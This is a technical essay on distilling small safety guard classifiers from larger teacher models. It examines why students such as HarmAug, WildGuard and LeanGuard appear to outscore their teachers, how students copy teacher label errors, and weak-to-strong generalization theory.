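Some small guards outscore the much larger models that labeled their training data. Often the student benefited from something besides the teacher's labels, or the test was biased in its favor. Superior knowledge is an unlikely reason. A different operating point can also raise the student's score, which can be tested by comparing the two models at the same false-alarm rate. Four other explanations need separate control runs.

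### Four explanations and their control runs

1. The student also learned from labels that did not come from the teacher. The control is to train it on the same texts with only the teacher's labels, and again with only the other labels. If the win disappears with the teacher's labels alone, the other labels produced it.
2. The student's training text resembles the test set. The control is to remove the similar text and retrain, or to test both models on prompts from a source that contributed nothing to the training data.
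3. The student learned a policy that is closer to the test set's policy than the teacher's is. If the teacher takes instructions, the control is to give it the ones that the test set's human labelers followed. If its policy is fixed, the control is to score both models only on texts where the two policies agree.
4. The experimenters picked the student's best run by its test score. The control is to pick the run on separate validation data and use the test set once. For a published result, a reader can check whether the worst reported variant still beats the teacher.

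A guard model can score much higher when the test text resembles its training text. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector with 184 million parameters reached an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on 200 prompts it had not seen. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guard that did best on 1,300 public prompts had 91.0% accuracy on them and 33.8% on 145 newly written ones.

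Overlap may not fully explain either drop. An F1 of zero means the detector caught no harmful prompts, so it may have been built to detect something else. The 145 new prompts were also harder, because they relied on context to disguise their intent. The teacher's score helps separate the effect of overlap from that of difficulty. If it falls as far as the student's on the new prompts, the prompts are probably just harder.

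Test scores don't distinguish a teacher that lacks knowledge from one that follows a different policy. If the test set's labelers counted profanity as harmful but the teacher's policy allows it, the teacher loses points on every message that is merely profane, even if it applies its own policy perfectly.

Picking the best run usually has a smaller effect. Lee and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.0076 in their student's average F1 over three training runs. With that much variation, the best of ten such runs would score about 0.012 above their mean.

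### HarmAug

HarmAug, which Lee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, distills Llama Guard 3 8B into DeBERTa-v3-large, a text encoder with 435 million parameters, and adds synthetic examples to the training data. The rest of the training data came from WildGuardMix, a dataset that *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced to train a guard of the same name. That guard did not learn from Llama Guard, so it is a useful comparison. The table gives F1 on four benchmarks.

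| Guard | Parameters | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardMix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.8061 | 0.4859 | 0.8551 | 0.6852 | 0.7080 |
| DeBERTa, no synthetic data | 435 million | 0.7092 | 0.6118 | 0.8379 | 0.7507 | 0.7274 |
| DeBERTa with synthetic data | 435 million | 0.7236 | 0.6283 | 0.8331 | 0.7576 | 0.7357 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.7268 | 0.6547 | 0.8596 | 0.7504 | 0.7479 |

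The student's average F1 is 0.028 above its teacher's, and about 70% of that lead exists without synthetic data. Adding synthetic data raises F1 by another 0.008, which could be chance with three runs per version. It improves AU-PRC much more clearly, from 0.7962 to 0.8362.

The student's higher average combines gains over the teacher of 0.14 on ToxicChat and 0.07 on WildGuardMix with losses of 0.08 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.02 on HarmBench. Without ToxicChat, the teacher's average would be higher, at 0.782 against 0.771. ToxicChat also accounts for the student's entire lead in AU-PRC. On ToxicChat, the teacher scores 0.4823 and the student 0.7553. Because AU-PRC covers every threshold, a shift of operating point cannot explain that difference.

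A policy mismatch might explain why a small student scores above its teacher. All three versions of Llama Guard do poorly on ToxicChat, with F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.58. Aegis-Guard, which another team made by fine-tuning the first Llama Guard on human labels under a different policy, scores 0.67, compared with 0.58 for the original. The fine-tuning changed more than the policy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

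On WildGuardMix, two other explanations apply at once. The student trained on the dataset's own training split, so its training text resembled the test. It also learned from the dataset's labels, most of which came from GPT-4. Lee and colleagues set λ, the weight on those labels in the distillation loss, to 0.5. They also used hard labels from the teacher, and in that case the loss reduces to cross-entropy against a blended target:

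m = (1 − λ) · t + λ · c

Here t is the teacher's verdict and c is the dataset's label, each either 0 or 1. With λ = 0.5, the target is 1 when both labels are harmful, 0 when both are safe, and 0.5 when they disagree. The student therefore learns to rank disputed texts above those labeled safe by both, which it could not have learned from Llama Guard's verdicts alone. If the dataset's labels follow the test's policy more closely than Llama Guard's verdicts do, the student can score above Llama Guard just by combining the two sets of labels.

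The scores fit this explanation. On all four benchmarks, the student's F1 score is within 0.03 of that of WildGuard, which was trained on the same dataset. On three of them, it differs from the score of its teacher, Llama Guard, by at least 0.07. These results suggest that the student resembles WildGuard more than Llama Guard, but comparing individual verdicts would give better evidence, because models with similar F1 scores can make different mistakes.

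In the ablations, Lee and colleagues trained nine students of different sizes and architectures on the augmented data, the smallest with 71 million parameters. All nine beat the teacher on WildGuardMix and eight beat it on ToxicChat, but none did on OpenAI Moderation or HarmBench. (The paper's appendix gives the teacher a slightly higher WildGuardMix score, 0.6998, and two of the nine students score below it.) Whether a student beats the teacher depends far more on the benchmark than on the student, which is further evidence that the cause is probably in the data.

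Two runs that are not in the paper or its appendix would settle much of this. One would train DeBERTa on the WildGuardMix texts with only Llama Guard's labels (λ = 0), and the other with only the dataset's labels (λ = 1). If the student trained on only Llama Guard's labels scored no higher than its teacher, the dataset's labels would explain the published student's higher score. If it still scored higher, it would have improved on Llama Guard without a second labeler. And if the student trained on only the dataset's labels did as well as the published one, Llama Guard's labels would have added nothing. Without these runs, all three outcomes are possible, so HarmAug is not evidence that a student can surpass its only supervisor.

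Lee and colleagues varied the temperature of the teacher's outputs and found that hard labels worked best, so the student's higher score did not depend on information in the teacher's confidence. That confidence may have contained little information anyway, since the teacher gave 12 of the 16 synthetic prompts printed in the appendix a harmfulness score of 0.98 or more.

They ran this comparison and the other ablations on the same four test sets and mention no validation set. Picking the best variant by its test scores can still be ruled out as the main cause of the student's higher score, because even the worst of the six language models they tried as sources of synthetic prompts gave an average F1 of 0.7295, above the teacher's 0.7080. The architecture mattered more, since RoBERTa-large, a similar encoder, reached only 0.7038, below the teacher's score. But the paper justifies DeBERTa by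 its type, its size and its results on general language benchmarks, so its scores on these test sets may not have decided the choice.

### WildGuard

WildGuard is a 7-billion-parameter guard based on the open model Mistral 7B. It judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses the request. GPT-4 supplied most of the labels for its 86,759 training items. The other labels include those for 1,888 prompts from real conversations, which came from OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic content filter. Rao and colleagues had people check a sample of 500 items, and GPT-4's labels matched their majority vote on 92% of prompts, 82% of replies and 95% of refusals.

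The test labels are majority votes by three human annotators, who judged each of 1,725 prompt-reply pairs. They agreed only moderately on harm, with a Fleiss kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for replies. They agreed more on refusals, with a kappa of 0.72.

GPT-4, the teacher, had some influence on the test labels. The researchers ran it on the test set and inspected every item where it disagreed with the annotators. Any correction moves a label toward GPT-4's verdict, so a student that still scores higher does so despite a slight disadvantage.

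The table compares GPT-4 and WildGuard by F1, in percent.

| Task | Test | GPT-4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Five public benchmarks | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| Harmful prompts | WildGuardMix | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| Harmful replies | Four public benchmarks | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| Harmful replies | WildGuardMix | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| Refusals | XSTest, with model replies | 98.1 | 92.8 |
| Refusals | WildGuardMix | 92.4 | 88.6 |

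The student scores slightly above its teacher on prompts, roughly level on replies and clearly below on refusals, so only the prompt results need explaining. A lucky training run doesn't explain them, because Rao and colleagues repeated the training with five other base models, and all six versions beat GPT-4 on both prompt averages.

The paper also controls for training text that resembles the test. The researchers removed one source of training data at a time and retrained. The next table shows the four prompt tests on which WildGuard scores above GPT-4, and the result on each after retraining without the most similar source.

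| Test | GPT-4 | WildGuard | Source removed | WildGuard without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.3 | 70.8 | Real conversations | 60.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.5 | 72.1 | Real conversations | 69.8 |
| Aegis | 84.4 | 89.4 | Prompts written by people | 79.4 |
| WildGuardMix, adversarial prompts | 81.6 | 85.5 | Synthetic adversarial prompts | 77.1 |

The student's lead disappears in every case. The drop on OpenAI Moderation is small enough to be noise, but the other three are between 8 and 10 points. A smaller training set can't explain the drop on ToxicChat, because the removed conversations made up only 2% of the data. ToxicChat consists of real requests to an online chatbot, and the 1,888 prompts removed were the only real conversations in the training set.

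Better labels are an unlikely explanation for the ToxicChat result. The Moderation API, which labeled the real conversations, has an F1 of only 25.4 on ToxicChat. However, its low score could come mostly from harms it misses, in which case its labels on the prompts it does flag might be accurate. Relabeling the 1,888 prompts with GPT-4 and retraining would show how much the choice of labeler matters.

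The student's five-point lead on Aegis is the closest it comes to a real win over the teacher. A different labeler cannot explain the lead, because GPT-4 labeled the 3,099 Aegis training prompts included in the training data. But the test has only 359 prompts, and 65% of them are harmful, which favors a guard that blocks readily. Rao and colleagues report F1 without the false-alarm rate, so the lead could still come from a shift in operating point.

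The policy explanation also remains open. The annotators received a definition of harm with four broad groups, such as privacy violations and misinformation, while GPT-4 was asked only whether the request should be answered "according to reasonable AI assistant policies". But GPT-4 did receive descriptions of the harm categories when it wrote synthetic prompts for the training data. The student could have learned from those examples a policy that GPT-4 was never given as a judge. The researchers tried judging prompts with more guidance and kept the one that worked best overall, which is a fair way to choose. They do not report a score for GPT-4 with the annotators' full instructions, the control needed to test this explanation.

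### A web filter trained on customer traffic

Web content filtering is a related task with a great deal of real data. A filter sorts web addresses into categories such as gambling, weapons or news so that an organization can block some categories. *Web Content Filtering Through Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Vörös, Bergeron and Berlin, 2023) used traffic from customers of the security company Sophos. Analysts had assigned many domains to one of 30 categories, and every address on a domain inherited the domain's label.

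The teacher was T5 Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on 10,000 of these labels. It then labeled 10 million addresses from domains the analysts had not covered. The students trained on 10 million addresses with the analysts' labels, on the teacher-labeled addresses, or on mixtures of both. The researchers scored teacher and students against the same analyst labels, on 110,624 addresses from domains absent from the training data and on 183,935 addresses that mostly came from familiar domains. The table gives accuracy, and the student columns show which labels the students learned from.

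| Model | Parameters | New domains, analysts' labels | New domains, teacher's labels | Familiar domains, analysts' labels | Familiar domains, teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Large (teacher) | 770 million | 0.463 | – | 0.927 | – |
| URLTran | 110 million | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.992 | 0.740 |
| BERTiny | 4.4 million | 0.375 | 0.462 | 0.987 | 0.608 |
| eXpose | 3.3 million | 0.315 | 0.450 | 0.978 | 0.490 |

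This study trains students on the teacher's labels alone and on the analysts' labels alone, two runs that HarmAug lacks. On new domains, URLTran scores half a point above its teacher when distilled on only the teacher's labels, so the gain doesn't come from a second source of labels. Students trained on only the analysts' labels do much worse on those domains.

The two runs do not use the same addresses, however. Analysts label popular domains first, and google.com alone accounts for 20% of the addresses they labeled. The addresses that only the teacher labeled come mainly from rare domains, as the test addresses do. URLTran's rise from 0.416 to 0.468 therefore reflects both different labels and more relevant text. A further run could easily separate these effects by having the teacher label the analysts' 10 million addresses as well and training a student on those labels.

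The student slightly beats its teacher on new domains, but on familiar domains it scores 0.740 against the teacher's 0.927. Its advantage is limited to the kind of address it trained on, whereas the teacher that labeled its training data handles both kinds.

Even the half-point lead is uncertain. Addresses on the same domain share a label, so the test has at most 43,996 independent cases, one for each domain, and the lead is only about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. Some of the lead may also come from a difference in format. T5 writes out its answer in words, and Vörös and colleagues counted any answer outside the 30 categories as an error. The students can only choose among those categories, and their training data excluded addresses for which T5 gave an answer outside them. However, the teacher's score is the best of seven training-set sizes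 on this test, which makes it harder to beat. Vörös and colleagues conclude that the smaller students match the teacher, and the evidence supports that for new domains.

### What a win that survives the controls would show

None of the three studies establishes that a student is more accurate than its teacher, although WildGuard's lead on Aegis may be an example. A clear case would show that a small model trained only on a larger model's verdicts can be more accurate than those verdicts on a particular kind of text, under a particular policy. The student would not have to know more than its teacher in general, because training might average out some of the teacher's random errors, and a student with a single task can devote all its capacity to it.

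PGR would almost certainly be positive too, because the student should score at least as well when trained on gold labels as it did when trained on the teacher's labels. But eliciting a stronger model's knowledge could not explain that positive PGR.

If a small student still outscores its teacher under full controls, its gain would therefore be most useful as a baseline for larger students. Suppose the small student gains two points over the teacher, and a much larger student trained on the same labels and texts gains five. Only the other three points could then be due to the larger student's strength.

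## Checking which of the teacher's errors the student copies

On a yes-or-no task, a student scores above its teacher only if it is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. Training pushes the student to agree with the teacher everywhere, including where it is wrong. How many errors the student copies depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether it can predict from the text which ones will be.

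### Random and systematic errors

Text classification researchers call random label errors "feature-independent" and systematic ones "feature-dependent" (*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, 2023). Random errors are unrelated to the text, and training tends to average them out.

Suppose someone flips 20% of a guard's training labels at random. Then 80% of the requests for bomb-making instructions are still labeled "harmful", and 80% of the requests for cake recipes are still labeled "harmless". The student minimizes its loss by outputting the share of harmful labels among similar texts, which is 0.8 for the bomb requests and 0.2 for the cake requests, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies both correctly. This requires enough examples of each kind of text. With five examples, there is a 6% chance that most of the labels are wrong, but with 25 the chance is about 0.04%.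 It also requires a sensible threshold, since a guard that blocks at 0.15 would now block the cake recipes.

Training on many examples does not average out a systematic error. Suppose the teacher labels every medical question about overdose "harmful", including one from a parent who wants to know how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. The student learns this rule as if it were the policy, and more teacher-labeled data only makes it more confident.

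Labels written by language models contain many errors of this kind. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compares labels from Llama-3-70B with artificially corrupted labels with a similar error rate. Llama's errors depended on how the classes were related, and its accuracy varied more from class to class. Cruz Filho and colleagues could write rules to override some of their teacher's labels only because the teacher consistently made the same kinds of error.

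Asking the teacher the same question several times finds only the labels that change between runs. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) had a GPT model classify every text three times, with some randomness in its sampling, and marked the texts on which its answers differed. The student classifiers were fairly robust to this noise. But if a teacher wrongly flags the parent's question all three times, its answers agree and this test misses the error.

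Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teacher language models to end a list of eight items after the seventh in about a fifth of their answers, then measured how often smaller student models copied the error. The students almost never made this mistake before they were fine-tuned on the teachers' answers. Afterward, they made it in roughly 19 to 23% of their samples, about as often as the teachers.

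The error almost never appeared when the teachers always chose the most likely next word, because ending the list early was never the most likely choice. For the same reason, a guard that samples its verdict instead of applying a threshold would reproduce random label errors too.

The training objective affected how fast the error spread. Li and colleagues also had the students write the answers and the teachers grade every word. With the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), the error rate rose by 13 to 23 points within 42 training steps. With the reverse divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), it rose by less than 0.05 points, because that objective barely adjusts choices the student rarely makes. Some students still picked up the error in longer runs. The usual distillation loss for guards uses the forward divergence, so it doesn't delay the error in this way.

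### The arithmetic of copied errors

Let *a* be the teacher's accuracy, *d* the share of the teacher's correct verdicts on which the student is wrong, and *h* the share of the teacher's errors that the student copies. On a yes-or-no task,

student accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)(1 − h)

The second term is valid only when there are two possible answers, because then a student that disagrees with the teacher's wrong verdict must be right. It fails for a guard that names the category of harm, since the student can replace one wrong category with another.

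Take 10,000 texts, a teacher with a = 0.85 and a student with d = 0.05. The teacher is right on 8,500 texts, and the student gets 425 of those wrong. The result then depends on the teacher's 1,500 errors:

- With h = 0.70, the student corrects 450 of them and its accuracy is 0.8525, a small win.
- With h = 0.80, it corrects 300 and its accuracy is 0.8375, a loss.

The student beats its teacher when h is below 1 − ad/(1 − a). The table gives this break-even value for three teachers.

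| Teacher's accuracy | Break-even h, d = 0.02 | Break-even h, d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

A student can easily beat a poor teacher, even if it copies most of the teacher's errors. But to beat a teacher with 95% accuracy, a student that mislabels 5% of the examples the teacher gets right (d = 0.05) has to correct more than 95% of the teacher's errors. Beating a weak teacher is therefore little evidence of how the same student would do with a good one.

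Papers rarely report h, but a reader can calculate it if they give the student's accuracy *s* and its rate of agreement with the teacher *g* on the same yes-or-no test:

h = 1/2 + (g − s) / (2(1 − a))

In the winning example, agreement is 0.9125, which gives h = 0.70, as expected. A student that agrees with its teacher less often than with the gold labels copies fewer than half of the teacher's errors.

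### Measuring d and h on gold labels

The measurement requires three labels for each test text: the gold label, the teacher's and the student's. The texts the teacher gets right are used to calculate d, and those it gets wrong are used to calculate h.

Since h depends only on the teacher's errors, measuring it precisely requires a large test set. A teacher with 85% accuracy makes 150 errors on 1,000 texts. A measured h of 0.70 then has a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.77, which includes the break-even value of 0.72.

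Mistakes in the gold labels inflate h. Suppose the teacher's true accuracy is 90% and 5% of the gold labels are wrong at random. The teacher will appear to make errors on 14% of the texts, but on nearly a third of these the teacher is right and the gold label is wrong. A good student will usually agree with the teacher on those texts, and each agreement counts as a copied error. People should therefore recheck the texts on which both models contradict the gold label, mixed with other texts so that they don't know which are which.

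A difference in operating point between the student and teacher also distorts h. A student that blocks more readily than its teacher will correct many of the teacher's missed harms while copying nearly all of the teacher's false alarms. It is better to adjust the student's threshold so that its false-alarm rate matches the teacher's, then calculate h separately for the two kinds of error.

The most useful step is to break both numbers down by kind of text. Suppose 600 of the teacher's 1,500 errors are false alarms on medical questions, and the other 900 are scattered. The student copies 570 of the medical errors and 480 of the others. Overall h is 0.70, but it is 0.95 on medical questions and 0.53 elsewhere. This suggests that the student has learned a rule, and the remedy is to correct the labels on medical questions. An experimenter should choose the kinds of text before looking at the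 errors, because any large set of errors contains some cluster that looks like a rule.

Published scores by category sometimes hint at copying. In the experiment by Cruz Filho and colleagues, three students trained on an 8-billion-parameter teacher's labels scored below Llama Guard 3 1B on hate and defamation and above it on physical harm, as their teacher did. On hate and defamation, the F1 scores were 0.513 for the teacher, between 0.46 and 0.49 for the students, and 0.634 for the 1B guard. On physical harm, they were 0.775 for the teacher, between 0.66 and 0.71 for the students, and 0.610 for the 1B guard. This pattern fits with copying, but F1 scores cannot show whether the students failed on the same prompts as the teacher.

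### Errors the student would have made anyway

Some texts are hard for every model, so a high h doesn't prove that the student learned the errors from its teacher. Checking this requires a comparison with the same student trained without the teacher, which a weak-to-strong experiment already includes as the ceiling model. If h₀ is the share of the teacher's errors that the ceiling model also makes, then h − h₀ is the part of h that comes from the teacher's labels.

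Suppose that in the example where the student beats its teacher, the ceiling model has h₀ = 0.40 and is wrong on 4% of the texts the teacher gets right, which gives it an accuracy of 0.906. The teacher's labels then account for 30 of the 70 percentage points in h. The student recovers very little of the accuracy gap between the teacher and the ceiling model, with a PGR of 0.0025 / 0.056, or about 0.04.

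*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used such controls across images, audio and text to measure how much distillation raises agreement with the teacher, separately where the teacher is right and where it is wrong. In the clearest case, a small language model that predicts the next character of Shakespeare's text, agreement rose by up to 10 points on the teacher's wrong predictions and by just over 2 on its correct ones. The paper concludes that distillation passes on errors disproportionately. But part of the difference may arise because a control model trained on the true answers already agrees with most of the teacher's correct predictions, which leaves less room for an increase there.

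A student can copy some of its teacher's errors and still make fewer errors overall. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares the same students trained with and without a teacher to classify sprays of particles from collisions. The distilled students inherited mistakes from their own teachers, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. A guard experiment should therefore report both h − h₀ and the corresponding change in d.

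### LeanGuard and randomly flipped labels

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran the most direct test of label errors in a guard. The paper is mainly about whether guards benefit from writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na used the 127,465 training examples from GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning. Each example has a reasoning text and three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses. Na trained LeanGuard, a text encoder with 395 million parameters, on the labels without the reasoning.

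LeanGuard's average F1 was 82.90 over three training runs, on 13 public test sets covering the three tasks. GuardReasoner scored 82.05 with 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion. The models also differ in architecture, so Na trained one Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters both with and without reasoning. It scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Reasoning made no measurable improvement on these tests, and LeanGuard needed about a hundredth of the computation.

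Na then flipped a share of the training labels at random and retrained. The table shows the resulting F1 for LeanGuard and for T5, a 220-million-parameter model that outputs its verdict as text. Each LeanGuard score comes from a single run, so the starting value differs slightly from the three-run average.

| Labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
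| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard loses only about 2.5 points when nearly a third of its training labels are wrong. With 10% of labels flipped, it matches the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner trained on the original labels. T5 declines almost twice as fast as LeanGuard, but the two models differ in size and design, so the cause is unclear. Na did not train a reasoning guard on flipped labels, so the experiment cannot show which type of guard is more robust to label errors.

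LeanGuard's small decline is consistent with random flips acting mainly like a loss of data. As a rough rule for simple classifiers, flipping a share ρ of the labels does as much harm as shrinking the dataset to (1 − 2ρ)² of its size, so flipping 20% is like keeping 36% of the data. LeanGuard scored 81.54 with 20% of the labels flipped, and 81.43 when Na trained it on a quarter of the data with no flips. It had far more examples than it needed, so losing some had little effect.

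Unlike random flips, a real teacher's errors can follow a pattern that the student learns. Suppose harmless questions about overdose make up 5% of the training prompts and the teacher flags all of them. Only 5% of the labels are wrong, a sixth as many as in Na's harshest test, but the student will learn to block every such question. The F1 score may not fall if the test set contains few of them. LeanGuard's results suggest that a guard can tolerate occasional random labeling mistakes, but they don't predict what happens when a guard learns from another model's verdicts. To test this, researchers could compare training on the teacher's real errors with training on an equal number of random flips.

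### Imitation in the 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues made this comparison in an appendix to their 2023 paper, using several sets of labels with the same error rate as a weak model's labels. In one set they flipped the labels of random examples. In the others they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. Students generalized much better from some sets than from others. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout training. Errors on the longest prompts follow a rule that is easy to learn, and students adopted them much faster than they adopted a real weak model's errors.

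A simpler experiment in the same appendix shows the difference most clearly. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for science questions. The weak supervisors used only some of the features and the students used more, so a student could reproduce every mistake its supervisor made. Students trained on the supervisors' labels hardly improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until accuracy was equally low, the students were much more accurate than their labels. Finally, the researchers added random flips to one weak supervisor's labels. The student trained on these labels removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it was about as accurate as that supervisor.

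In the main experiments, where real weak models wrote the labels, the student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student copies errors. On reward modeling with a large gap between the two models, the student's accuracy on gold labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of one pass through the data. Models normally overfit by seeing the same examples repeatedly, but this student had seen each example at most once and was overfitting to the supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

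An experimenter can easily look for the decline in guard distillation by saving the student at intervals during training and calculating h and d for each saved version. If h keeps rising after d has leveled off, further training is mostly teaching the student the teacher's errors.

The confidence loss, which rewards a student for being confident in its own predictions, reduced imitation mainly where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of its best cases, the student agreed with the supervisor less often than it was correct. On these yes-or-no tasks, that means the student copied fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

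Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. They called this surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to imitate. They suggested that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Part of the trend may have a simpler cause, which is that larger students would make fewer of those errors with any training, so h₀ falls with size and lowers h.

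### Students smaller than their teacher

In the 2023 trend, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, so a guard much smaller than its teacher might copy more. However, that trend comes from students stronger than their supervisors, and later evidence on smaller students does not clearly support the inference.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found the opposite trend in their Shakespeare experiment. They varied the student's width from 10% to 100% of the teacher's and measured how much more the students agreed with the teacher than control models did. As width increased, this excess agreement grew more than fivefold on the teacher's errors and about 2.4-fold on its correct predictions. The narrowest students copied the fewest errors, presumably because they lacked the capacity to reproduce the teacher in detail. However, these networks had no pretraining, while most distilled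 guards start from a pretrained model. The students also learned partly from the true answers.

The student's size may hardly matter for errors that are easy to learn. Li and colleagues trained students with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on answers from the same 9-billion-parameter teacher. The planted error rose by 20.5, 23.2 and 22.6 points respectively, with overlapping intervals.

The type of error plausibly matters more than the size of the student, though this is again an inference. Even a tiny guard can learn to react to a word such as "overdose" the way the teacher does. But it may not represent an intricate role-play scenario well enough to copy the teacher's misjudgment of it, and will make errors of its own. Small guards would then have a high h on simple surface patterns and a high d on complicated texts. Calculating h and d for each kind of text, with students of several sizes,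 would test this.

### When the student's data differ from the teacher's

Errors based on surface patterns often start in the teacher's training data. If most messages in those data that mention overdose are harmful, a model can score well by treating the word as a sign of harm. This is a spurious correlation, because the word predicts the label in the training data without determining it. The harmless questions about overdose, where the shortcut fails, form a minority group.

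In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (accepted at ICLR 2026), Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied how such groups affect a stronger student. They compared the minority's share of the teacher's labeled training data, η_ℓ, with its share of the unlabeled data that the teacher then labels for the student, η_u. In their linear regression model, the student always beats its teacher if the two shares are equal and the student has enough data. As the shares move apart, the gain tends to shrink, and it can disappear even with unlimited data.

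The formulas are simplest when the student has unlimited data and represents the groups in a way unrelated to the teacher's. Leaving out a common factor, the errors beyond the lowest achievable are

teacher: p + (η_t − η_ℓ)² · m

student: 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² · m

Here η_t is the minority's share of the test data, m measures how far apart the groups are, and p is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the teacher's representation of the groups. For p = 2, m = 20, η_ℓ = 0.4 and η_t = 0.5, the teacher's error is 2.2. If the student's data also have a minority share of 0.4, its error is 1, less than half the teacher's. If the share is 0.1, its error is 2.8, which is worse than the teacher's.

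Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets, using pretrained vision models in which they trained only the final layer. In one dataset, the background usually matches the species of bird, and the minority examples are those where it doesn't. With a teacher trained on balanced data, raising the minority's share in the student's data helped. With a teacher trained on unbalanced data, the student gained most when its own data were similarly unbalanced. Balancing the student's data, a standard remedy for spurious correlations, steadily reduced that gain because it added minority examples, which this teacher labels unreliably.

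To fix this, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the labels less. This gave higher average accuracy than ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. It also raised accuracy on the worst-performing group, by a relative 21% on the bird dataset. Changing the loss alone does not reliably help, since Burns and colleagues saw no benefit from it and Na's guard scored about a point lower with it.

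The same mismatch can easily arise in guard distillation. A developer may use a teacher trained on public attack collections, where nearly every mention of overdose is harmful, to label customer traffic, where most mentions are innocent. Adding more of that traffic would seem to improve the data but would give the student more of the teacher's false alarms to copy. Nobody has tested the theory on guard models, and the developer of a guard often can't find out what its teacher trained on. The developer can still have people label a few hundred of the innocent-looking messages that the teacher flagged, before training a student on the rest.

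## Finding out whether the gain depends on a stronger student

Theorists have several explanations for how a student trained only on a teacher's labels can become more accurate than the teacher. Some apply to any student, even one smaller than its teacher, and others require a student that learned more in pretraining. Only a gain that depends on the student's greater knowledge bears on supervising stronger models, so an experimenter should rule out the explanations that apply to any student before claiming such a gain.

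### Errors the student cannot express

The least demanding mechanism is filtering, in which the student leaves out some of the teacher's errors because it cannot reproduce them. We can calculate this effect exactly when the models output numbers, such as a probability of harm, and squared error measures their distance from the truth.

Let f be the correct score for each text and g = f + e the teacher's score, so that e is the teacher's error. Suppose the student can produce any weighted sum of a fixed set of features, as when an experimenter freezes a pretrained network and trains only its last layer. With enough labels, training finds the student function closest to g. Both the truth and the error split into two parts:

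f = f_in + f_out

e = e_in + e_out

The student can express the parts marked "in". The parts marked "out" are perpendicular to everything it can express, meaning that their product with any function the student can produce averages to zero over the texts. The closest function to g is therefore f_in + e_in, which differs from the truth by e_in − f_out. Because these two parts are perpendicular, their squares add as in Pythagoras's theorem. With ‖e‖² as the average of e² over all texts,

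teacher's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖f_out‖²

gain = ‖e_out‖² − ‖f_out‖²

The student copies e_in in full, drops e_out, and pays for f_out, the part of the truth it cannot express.

A student can outperform its teacher without being a stronger model. For example, a student that counts words and ignores their order cannot copy the teacher's errors that depend on word order, but it also misses every true distinction that depends on it. If avoiding those errors helps more than missing those distinctions hurts, the student outperforms the teacher, however large the teacher is.

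As a two-dimensional example, let each function be a point in a plane, and suppose the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis. The truth is at (3, 0), teacher A at (4, 2) and teacher B at (5, 1), so both teachers have a squared error of 5. A student trained on A's labels ends at (4, 0), with an error of 1, while one trained on B's labels ends at (5, 0), with an error of 4. If the truth and both teachers move up by 1, the student can no longer match the truth exactly, and its error rises by 1 in each case.

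| Truth | Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | A, at (4, 2) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | B, at (5, 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | A, at (4, 3) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| (3, 1) | B, at (5, 2) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The last column gives the squared distance between student and teacher, which *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) calls the misfit. When the student can express the truth, the gain equals the misfit, as in the first two rows.

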